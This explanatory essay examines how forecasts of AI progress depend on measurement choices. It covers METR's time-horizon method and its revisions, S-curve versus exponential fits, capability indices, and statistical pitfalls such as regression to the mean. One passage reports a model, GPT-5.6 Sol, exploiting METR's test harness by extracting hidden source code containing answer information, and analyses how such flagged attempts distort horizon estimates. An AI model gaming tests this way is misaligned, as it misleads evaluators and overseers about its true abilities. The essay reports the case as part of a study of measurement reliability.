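OpenAI could look for its ceiling by having people read the questions, but for many indicators nobody can inspect the limit. In a 2004 *Nature* paper, *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, Andrew Tatem of Oxford University and colleagues fitted one straight line to the winning times of the men's Olympic 100 metres and another to the women's. According to Scientific American, the men's data ran from 1900 to 2004 and the women's from 1928 to 2004. The women's times were falling faster. According to The Independent, the lines were projected to cross at the 2156 Games, with the women's race won in 8.079 seconds and the men's in 8.098.

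The date was very uncertain because calculating it meant dividing by the difference between the two slopes, which was small. Tatem and colleagues gave a 95% interval from 2064 to 2788, with a central date of 2156. They allowed for scatter around the two lines but assumed that both would stay straight.

*Sprint research runs into a credibility gap* (Rice, 2004), a reply in *Nature*, extends the lines further, to about 2636, "when times of less than zero seconds will be recorded". Calling Bullshit, a site about misleading uses of data, reproduces the letter.

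Rice's argument proves that the lines must bend, but not when. Most straight lines are approximations, and these two might hold until 2156 and fail later, but this is a weak defence of a projection that extended 76 years of women's results by another 152. Sprinters would also have to keep improving at the same pace until they reached 8.1 seconds, although extra training usually brings diminishing gains. Women's times soon began to diverge from the line. Rice's date implies that the line falls by about 0.017 seconds a year, which puts it at about 10.3 seconds in 2024, when Julien Alfred won the Olympic final in 10.72.

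Zero seconds is an obvious floor for sprint times, but the true floor is the fastest time a human can run, which is higher and unknown. Fitting the lines to the logarithm of the times would have prevented negative values but would not have located the true floor. Tatem and colleagues wrote that there was "no indication that a plateau has been reached", but with a single winning time for each Games, the start of a plateau would be hard to see. Tatem did not claim much for the projection. In HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters -- Maybe*, Tatem says, "I am no sports scientist or physiologist," and explains that the idea came up in a conversation about the Olympics during work on malaria estimates for Kenya.

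Putting the data on a scale that respects the bounds doesn't prevent this kind of crossing, because any two straight lines with different slopes meet somewhere. OpenAI's report also covers tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, where the agents' success rate rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. In log-odds that is a gain of 0.18 a month, faster than the 0.15 for the shorter tasks. If both lines continue, they meet after about 14 months at 87%, and from then on the agents would do better on the longer tasks. A small difference between two slopes, each drawn through two readings, is very little evidence that this will happen, though it is possible, since the time a person needs is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

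## What happens when the measuring scale itself changes?

In January 2026, METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, revised how it measures AI progress, and the estimated pace rose by about a quarter although no AI model had changed. METR publishes the time horizon of leading models, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. With version 1.1 of the measurement, the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

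The time horizon is a rescaled indicator, because METR calculates its hours using a conversion it designed. A rescaled indicator can move because what it tracks has changed or because its makers have changed the conversion, and the two changes look the same on a chart.

### How pass rates become hours

METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR also pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which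 that probability is 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and doesn't directly measure how long the model can work unattended. The model also doesn't have an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt.

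A March 2026 research note by METR gives the formula. If a model has horizon h, its chance p of passing a task of length t satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

where β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the log-odds of passing. If β stays the same and the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the log-odds of passing any given task rise in a straight line. Exponential growth in time horizons is thus the log-odds line from the projection of OpenAI's success rates, in different units. The hours have no ceiling, but the pass rates beneath them do.

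Small changes in those pass rates produce large changes in the estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve, a model with twice the horizon would pass 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, so an error of ten points in the pass rate on long tasks changes the estimated horizon by a factor of two.

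Errors of that size are easy to make because there are few tasks of any one length. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks in one range of a few hours on the original chart, and with 14 tasks the standard error of a pass rate near 50% is about 13 percentage points. The fitted curve also uses tasks of other lengths, which reduces the error. Many of these 14 tasks are cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems, and a developer could train a model on similar ones, which would raise its horizon more than its general ability.

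The precision of a time horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks METR has, and repeating attempts at the same task adds little. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that in 83% of cases a model's attempts at the same task all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

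### Version 1.1

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and few remained that the best models failed. METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, which raised the total from 170, by the count in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), to 228 in version 1.1. When METR estimated the horizons again, older models' horizons fell and GPT-5's rose by 55%.

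Revisions to the two models' horizons are enough to explain the faster trend. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 29 months apart, which is 5.3 doublings at a rate of one every 165 days. Raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% adds 0.6 of a doubling. If GPT-4's horizon fell by 40%, a figure I chose for illustration, that would add another 0.7. The total would then be 6.7 doublings in 29 months, or one every 131 days.

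The same revision cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which changes projected crossing dates. For example, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects when horizons will reach a working day, week, month and year. A working month is 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026.

| Version and window | Doubling time | Months to 167 hours | Crossing date |
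|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, since 2023 | 165 days | 21 | October 2027 |
| 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 16 | June 2027 |
| 1.0, since 2024 | 109 days | 14 | March 2027 |
| 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 11 | January 2027 |

Changing the version moves the date by two and a half to four months, and starting the window a year later moves it by five to seven. The starting level is 12 hours throughout the table, so the table shows only the effect of the slope.

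The published error ranges do not fully cover a change like this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the newer estimate since 2023, and the older estimate of 165 days falls just outside it. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates, but acknowledges that its ranges leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

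Version 1.1 is probably the better measurement, since it has more tasks and fewer broken ones. But a forecaster who compared GPT-5's old horizon with a newer model's horizon on version 1.1 would mistake the 55% revision for nearly three months of progress at the newer pace. Recalculating the whole history on one version before fitting a line avoids this error.

### Readings beyond the longest tasks

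By February 2026, METR was describing the expanded suite as nearly saturated. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model passes most of the tasks, the results give little evidence about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve.

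The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the width to the shortage of very long tasks, guesswork in many of their lengths, and saturation. With β held at 0.6, the ends of the interval correspond to pass rates of about 38% and 73% on 12-hour tasks. They are 3.6 doublings apart, or 16 months of progress at the version 1.1 pace.

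In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The method had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had inflated the best models' horizons. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed the 50% horizons of earlier models less.

METR also changed every failure in Opus 4.6's record on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a pass, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. A model's published horizon could therefore fall even though the model had become more reliable.

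A few tasks can affect the horizon estimate as much as the shape of the curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a small number of tasks can change the estimate.

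The task lengths are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of tasks the length is an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid human times. METR thinks four in five of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which would make the best models' horizons too long. A rough correction for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

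Errors in the human task times affect the trend less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the results and found that a systematic error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged and shifts a crossing date by a fixed amount, about five months for a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper.

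What counts as a pass can matter more than any of this. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same agent software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. eWEEK's July 2026 report on the test gives the three results:

| Treatment of flagged attempts | Estimated 50% horizon |
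|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
| Remove from the data | 71 hours |
| Count as passes | More than 270 hours |

The highest and lowest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the three robust. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure makes sense for measuring what the model achieved honestly, but it may understate what the model could have done if it had tried to solve the task properly.

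### The November 2026 suite

METR replaced the saturated suite in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons are doubling about every 110 days. That pace falls between version 1.1's estimates for the windows starting in 2023 and 2024.

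The new suite addresses the shortage of long tasks, so horizons above 16 hours are no longer automatically outside the measurable range. It also includes more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A doubling time measured on the checkable tasks is weak evidence of how fast models are improving at open-ended work.

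Longer tasks also raise a problem of definition that adding more of them won't solve. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that its task distribution is loosely defined, and that different reasonable ways of extending it could give quite different trends. For example, its tasks are self-contained, but most human projects that last months require collaboration, so anyone building a month-long task has to decide whether to include it.

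### Which axis?

The time horizon is at least measured in human working time, a unit people understand. Most benchmark scores have no natural unit. A score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and the benchmark's makers could have chosen a different mixture of questions. If they had included more questions of medium difficulty, the same models would have made their biggest gains at a different time.

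Such a score can rank models, but it can't measure the gaps between them, and calculating a slope requires those gaps. Suppose three models are released a year apart, with horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours and a β of 0.6 for each. The table describes these models on four axes.

| Axis | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours | 1 | 4 | 16 | Speeding up |
| Doublings since year 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Steady |
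| Pass rate on 1-hour tasks | 50% | 70% | 84% | Slowing down |
| Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | 16% | 30% | 50% | Speeding up |

None of the rows is wrong, but a forecaster who draws a straight line has to choose one, and the data don't show which one will stay straight.

This argument also partly applies to time horizons. METR assumed that task difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve instead and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than the standard method on all 12 of their measures.

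The models most affected had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and mostly date from the GPT-4 era, when the window since 2023 begins. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the pattern to continue for tasks longer than today's. Another flat stretch could lie ahead, where horizons would jump with little gain in ability, or a steep one, where they would stall.

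### Putting many tests on one scale

One reply to the units argument is to put different tests on a common scale. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how the two compare, so a model that has taken only one of them can be placed on the same scale. The "Rosetta Stone" paper and the Epoch Capabilities Index do this with item-response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test together, choosing the values that best predict the observed scores.

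The common scale solves the problem of saturation because new, harder tests can extend it upwards. It is also less arbitrary. Its zero point and the size of a point are still free choices, but neither affects the ratio of two slopes, so the speed-up in the index's growth from 6 to 14 points a year would be proportionally the same in any units. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that a point on the index, unlike an hour of human work, has no everyday meaning.

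The readings are also more precise. Epoch AI scores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about five and a half months of progress, compared with 16 months for the interval on Opus 4.6's time horizon.

But the common scale still rests on the assumptions that ability is a single number and that a particular curve relates it to score. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, which could make a steady trend look like an acceleration. The choice of tests matters too. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have focused their training. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, although there was too little early data to be confident.

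The two approaches may be more similar than they look. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). They suggest that METR's method may inadvertently estimate general ability on its tasks more than the human time it is named after.

The two scales agree about the recent past, but this is only somewhat reassuring. *METR Time Horizons* interpreted version 1.1 as showing that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, acknowledged that this could be an artefact of METR's tasks, and checked it against the Epoch index, which had also sped up roughly twofold in 2024. The agreement makes a quirk in METR's suite a less likely explanation for the faster growth, but it does not rule out a bias that both scales share, such as a concentration on skills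 that developers train for.

Even the date of the speed-up depends on whose models are on the chart. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) split the index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of notes begun in 2024. The rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, but for Anthropic's only in late 2025. Since the chart of the best models follows whichever company is ahead, a forecaster could mistake one speed-up at each company for an industry that keeps accelerating.

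### Converting an index into hours

The Epoch index covers new models quickly, while METR can take weeks to test one and skips some. Forecasters have therefore used models that have both an index score and a time horizon to estimate the horizon of models that have only an index score.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tests the results against companies' internal data by comparing the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations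 predicted.

An 80% horizon of about 12 minutes fits OpenAI's published success rates. Its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. If their success falls with task length as steeply as Opus 4.6's did on METR's tasks, both rates imply a 50% horizon of about two hours, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

The conversion also seems to give longer horizons than METR measured. If the 26.7 hours are an 80% horizon, as Naam's comparison implies, the 50% horizon must be longer. Yet in November the best public models had a 50% horizon of at most 27 hours on METR's new suite. Either the conversion extended the old trend too far, or the new suite is a stricter scale than the old one.

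Some gap between METR's tasks and office work is unsurprising. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR's human times also come from professionals who lack context on the task, so a job that takes them two hours might take an experienced employee much less.

Naam records three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure to convert. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't explain the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's internal work. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so the best models on the index are not the ones OpenAI's staff use. That could explain part of the 133-fold gap, but not the 33-fold one, which compares the same models. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so Naam could not check this directly.

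The remaining objection, which could explain a lot, is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. An employee may ask for an analysis of data that doesn't exist, or for an experiment that cannot work. Such tasks put a hidden cap on the success rate, and the closer the cap is to 80%, the more it shortens the 80% horizon. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, the 80% horizon would be about 3 times shorter if 10% of tasks were impossible, 10 times shorter at 15%, and nearly 50 times shorter at 18%. The 50% horizon would shrink by less than half even at 15%, so comparing 50% horizons would be much safer. Those differ about 13-fold, with METR's at 27 hours for the best public models and OpenAI's internal one at roughly two hours.

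## Can a few readings tell steady growth from the start of a plateau?

Even on an agreed scale, a run of rising readings does not show whether growth is about to slow. Forecasters who expect a slowdown usually fit an S-curve (also called a logistic curve), which starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling. A success rate has a known ceiling of 100% or a little less, and its S-curve is the log-odds line described earlier. A time horizon has no built-in ceiling, so the forecaster has to estimate one from the readings.

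### A ceiling that hardly shows

An S-curve has three parameters:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the indicator reaches half its ceiling and its gains per period start to shrink. Long before the midpoint, the curve is close to the exponential E(t) = K·e^(r(t − t₀)). The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{y}{E} = 1 - \frac{y}{K}$$

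An indicator at 1% of its ceiling is therefore 1% below the exponential curve, and one at 10% is 10% below. The table shows four indicators that start at about 1 and at first double every period.

| Period | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
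| 8 | 72 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 12 | 98 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 |

In period 4, the indicators with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 differ by less than 2%. In period 12, one is more than three times the other.

Forecasting is even harder than the table suggests, because the growth rate is also unknown and a slightly slower exponential can closely fit early readings from a curve that later levels off. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and the forecaster has one reading for each period from 0 to 4. An exponential that doubles every 1.05 periods passes within 2.5% of all five readings. By period 12 it reaches about 2,800, while the true curve is at 98.

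Real readings are much noisier than 2.5%, as the wide interval around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon showed. METR cites this problem as a reason not to fit an S-curve to time horizons. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the readings can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

Epidemiologists met the same problem in 2020. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (PNAS), Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Covid-19 data from Spain. A slowdown in new infections during the growth phase did not show when the epidemic would peak, or even whether the lockdown was strong enough to make it peak. Better data would not have solved this, since the forecasts also diverged quickly with error-free synthetic data. The researchers concluded that forecasters can give probabilities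 for different outcomes but not a precise date.

The ceiling is much easier to see past the midpoint. In the table, the indicator with a ceiling of 100 grows by less than a factor of two between periods 6 and 8, whereas steady growth would have quadrupled it.

### An S-curve through fifteen models

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, with a midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper, which would mean that the gains were already shrinking.

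They do not give the ceiling in hours, but the date of the midpoint limits how high it can be. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve fits the data closely enough that it can be at most about 20 minutes above that reading. The curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so half the ceiling is less than about 2 hours 37 minutes, and the ceiling is at most a little over five hours.

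The main evidence for the S-curve is its small error. The table gives the mean squared error of five curves, measured on the horizons themselves. The last three curves are versions of a model that has separate components for the base model and its step-by-step reasoning.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Error in the horizons | 27 |
| METR's exponential | Error in the logarithm of the horizons | 340 |
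| Two components, S-curves | Likelihood of the task results | 204 |
| Two components, flexible splines | Likelihood of the task results | 512 |
| Two components, exponentials | Likelihood of the task results | 2,875 |

The unit must be squared minutes, since the horizons were a few hours at most. The typical error is then about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

The comparison favours the S-curve, the only one of the five fitted to minimise the error in the table. Measuring error in minutes also makes the result depend almost entirely on the newest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 20% adds about 750 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes by half adds 4. METR's exponential was fitted to weight equal percentage errors equally, so it is somewhat less accurate on the newest models in order to fit the older ones. The S-curve also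 has an extra parameter.

The last row shows how much the fitting target matters. The two-component exponential model approaches a plain exponential as its reasoning component shrinks to zero, so it should fit at least as well as a plain exponential. Yet its error is more than eight times that of METR's curve. The errors are therefore weak evidence about which shape is right.

There is a serious argument behind the two-component model, which multiplies a base component by a reasoning component, each with its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows rapidly until the last one passes its midpoint, and then levels off. On this view, scaling up the models drove the early growth, reasoning took over in late 2024, and the line on METR's chart stays straight only if someone keeps inventing new components. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for the base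 component and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning component. The model's projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

That second date also shows how hard the problem is. With the same 15 models, one S-curve puts the decisive midpoint in June 2025, and two S-curves put it a year later.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call the error comparison unfair and note that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". The paper's title is a question, but its running header reads "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

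### What the next models did

The single S-curve was already doubtful when the paper came out. Seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, a model that was not among the 15. Cotra gives the model's horizon as about five hours, roughly the highest ceiling the curve allows.

Kinniment and colleagues reported that by November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new suite. That figure is not strictly comparable with the single S-curve's ceiling, because the suites differ. But even if the ceiling rose by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did in version 1.1, it would be only about eight hours, so the single S-curve was wrong.

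The two-component curve is harder to reject from the horizon lengths it predicts. METR's older exponential doubled every seven months, which takes GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to almost 7 hours by July 2026. The reasoning component then still had nearly half its growth to come, so the plateau could have been at 14 hours or more on the old suite. The pace of growth is better evidence against the curve. In November, when horizons should have been levelling off under this model, they were doubling about every 110 days, nearly twice the older rate.

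Nguyen and Fithian add a useful check on the exponential trend. METR's method estimates a model's horizon without using its release date, so it does not build steady growth into the chart.

The November results do not rule out a plateau in work that a program cannot check. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

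### Who has to prove what

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the Pennsylvania curve as its main example of a common mistake, which is to conclude that exponential growth is ending now because it must end eventually. Alexander's other examples are United Nations projections that falling birth rates would flatten out and forecasts that solar power installations would level off. Forecasters repeated both predictions year after year while the trends continued.

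Alexander thinks the best way to predict a slowdown is to understand what produces the trend. An engineer who knows how ramjets work can estimate their top speed. Someone who lacks that understanding should fall back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for a years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

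$$P = \frac{s}{a + s}$$

Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives a = 7, so the chance of a break within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The median is seven more years, and the average under this rule is infinite. Alexander therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level. He thinks they should either present a model of how AI progress works or explain why they reject Lindy's law.

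The argument works against a confident prediction of a plateau, but it has several weak points. Except for airspeed records, which did level off, its examples are all failed predictions of a slowdown. They therefore can't show how often such predictions succeed. Successful ones may be common but less memorable.

Lindy's law also needs a starting date, and its estimate depends heavily on which one is used. The faster pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index dates from September 2024, so that trend is about two years old and, under the law, has a 50% chance of ending within two more. Projected crossing dates usually rely on the recent pace. Going from a horizon of 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or between nine and ten months at one doubling every 110 days. The chance of the trend breaking before then is about 10% if the trend is seven years old and 28% if it is two.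 A break would usually delay the crossing without preventing it.

The rule also assumes that the forecaster is looking at a random moment in the trend's life. But people start drawing charts when growth has become spectacular, which may be late in the process.

Both sides also bear the burden of proof. Someone who gives a plateau a 22% chance within two years is following Lindy's law, and a government might reasonably plan for a chance that large. Ge and colleagues claimed little more than this when they called a plateau plausible. A forecaster who names a crossing date is assuming that no ceiling will stop the indicator before then, and needs a reason for that too.

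### How long it takes to see an acceleration

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a few quick results that growth is speeding up. Li and colleagues calculate how many results an observer would need to be sure. In their model, AI progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random times. The average wait between improvements stays the same if progress is steady, but gets shorter with each improvement if AI is speeding up its own development.

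The observer records the first n waits and then decides once which kind of growth produced them. Suppose the observer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration. The number of improvements needed is then approximately

$$n \approx 3.19\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. The evidence builds up in proportion to ℓ²n³. This is the same cube law that governs the precision of a fitted slope, since the observer is in effect estimating the slope of the arrival rate.

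The table applies the formula to Li and colleagues' illustrative case, in which each doubling of capability takes about 24% less time than the one before. There, the model's capability becomes infinite after a finite time, an event they call the explosion. The last column gives the share of the expected time to the explosion that remains when the observer can decide.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth in capability by then | Expected time left |
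|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 60% |
| 5% | 45 | 9-fold | 43% |
| 10% | 29 | 16-fold | 34% |
| 100% | 8 | 256-fold | 12% |

If progress comes in many small steps, the acceleration shows while there is still plenty of time left. If it comes in large jumps, the observer learns about it very late. With capability doubling at each step and the first doubling expected to take 4.5 months, the explosion is expected after 19 months, and eight doublings take about 17 of them. (The formula is least accurate for steps this large.)

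Real observers are worse off than the one in the model, who knows the baseline rate, knows how strong the acceleration would be if it existed, and sees every improvement as it happens. Not knowing the baseline would raise the number of improvements needed by perhaps 60%, although Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown and could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements is enough. An observer who repeats the test after every new model also needs a stricter standard, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

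METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure acceleration inside an AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The interval excludes 1, which is decent evidence that the pace rose. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

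A higher pace after a lower one is also only two readings of the pace. They fit a one-time increase, after which progress continues at the new speed, as well as a self-reinforcing acceleration. If a threshold is ten years away at the old pace, it is five years away at double the pace, and about two years and two months away if the pace then keeps doubling every year. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year off, and lists ways the extrapolation could fail, including bottlenecks and errors in the estimates.

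### Friday, 13 November 2026

The hyperbola that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted to world population in 1960 extended a real acceleration. For most of the two thousand years in their data, a larger population had also grown faster in percentage terms. Their curve was

$$N(t) = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the population becomes infinite at the date t*, here 13 November 2026.

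The curve did fairly well for a while. Starting from the 3 billion people alive in 1960, it reaches 6 billion in 1993, and the world got there in 1999. But it then reaches 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. The percentage growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and then birth rates fell in country after country. When the predicted Friday came, there were a little over 8 billion people. Two thousand years of readings showed that growth was accelerating, but they contained no information about when the acceleration would stop.

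As an indicator rises, its percentage growth rate falls on a logistic curve, stays constant on an exponential and rises on a hyperbola. Over a short window, these differences can be too small to measure. METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola for the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. That is evidence against a strong acceleration in those years, but not much evidence about what has happened since.

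Reaching infinity at a finite date also depends on instant feedback. Li and colleagues show that their model never reaches infinity if each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy, however short. With a three-month delay, the model still grows faster than any exponential, and the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months. The delayed model therefore still crosses every finite threshold at some date.

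## How much should one period's change move the date?

Forecasters usually have to respond to new readings long before they have enough of them to establish a trend. The score had been rising 1 point a month when it jumped from 60 to 65 instead of 61. The projected date for reaching 90 was 29 months away if the score returned to its old trend line, and 5 months away if it kept rising 5 points a month. A sensible estimate lies between the two, depending on how much of the 4-point surprise is likely to last.

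### Regression to the mean

Part of a surprising reading is usually noise, and the noise in one reading is a poor predictor of the noise in the next. An extreme reading therefore tends to precede a less extreme one, which is called regression to the mean.

The term "regression" comes from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who published the height data behind what he called the law of regression in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. In *Natural Inheritance*, he estimated that children deviate from the average height two-thirds as far as their parents do. If a couple's combined average is 3 inches above the norm, their children will be about 2 inches above it. The effect appears whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated, without any force pulling families towards the middle. It also works in reverse, so unusually tall children have, on average, less unusual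 parents.

After an extreme reading, an indicator with a trend falls back towards its trend line. If the old trend still holds, the score should fall from 65 towards 62, the line's value for next month.

People rarely allow for regression to the mean. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 108 psychology graduate students that a randomly chosen person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that a score is the sum of a true value and a random error. They asked for a range that would contain the person's true IQ. Since the average is 100, a score of 140 is more likely to include an error that raised it than one that lowered it. If errors make up a tenth of the variance in scores, the best guess is 136. But 73 of the students gave ranges centred on 140, and 11 gave ranges centred above it.

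In another of their experiments, students predicted the college grades of ten people from one percentile score each. One group learned that the scores were the grades in percentile form, so they only had to convert them. Another learned that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, and that a person's results could vary a lot with sleep and mood. The second group should have kept its predictions much closer to the average for all students. Yet a difference of 10 percentile points moved its predicted grades by 0.29 of a grade point, compared with 0.30 for the first group.

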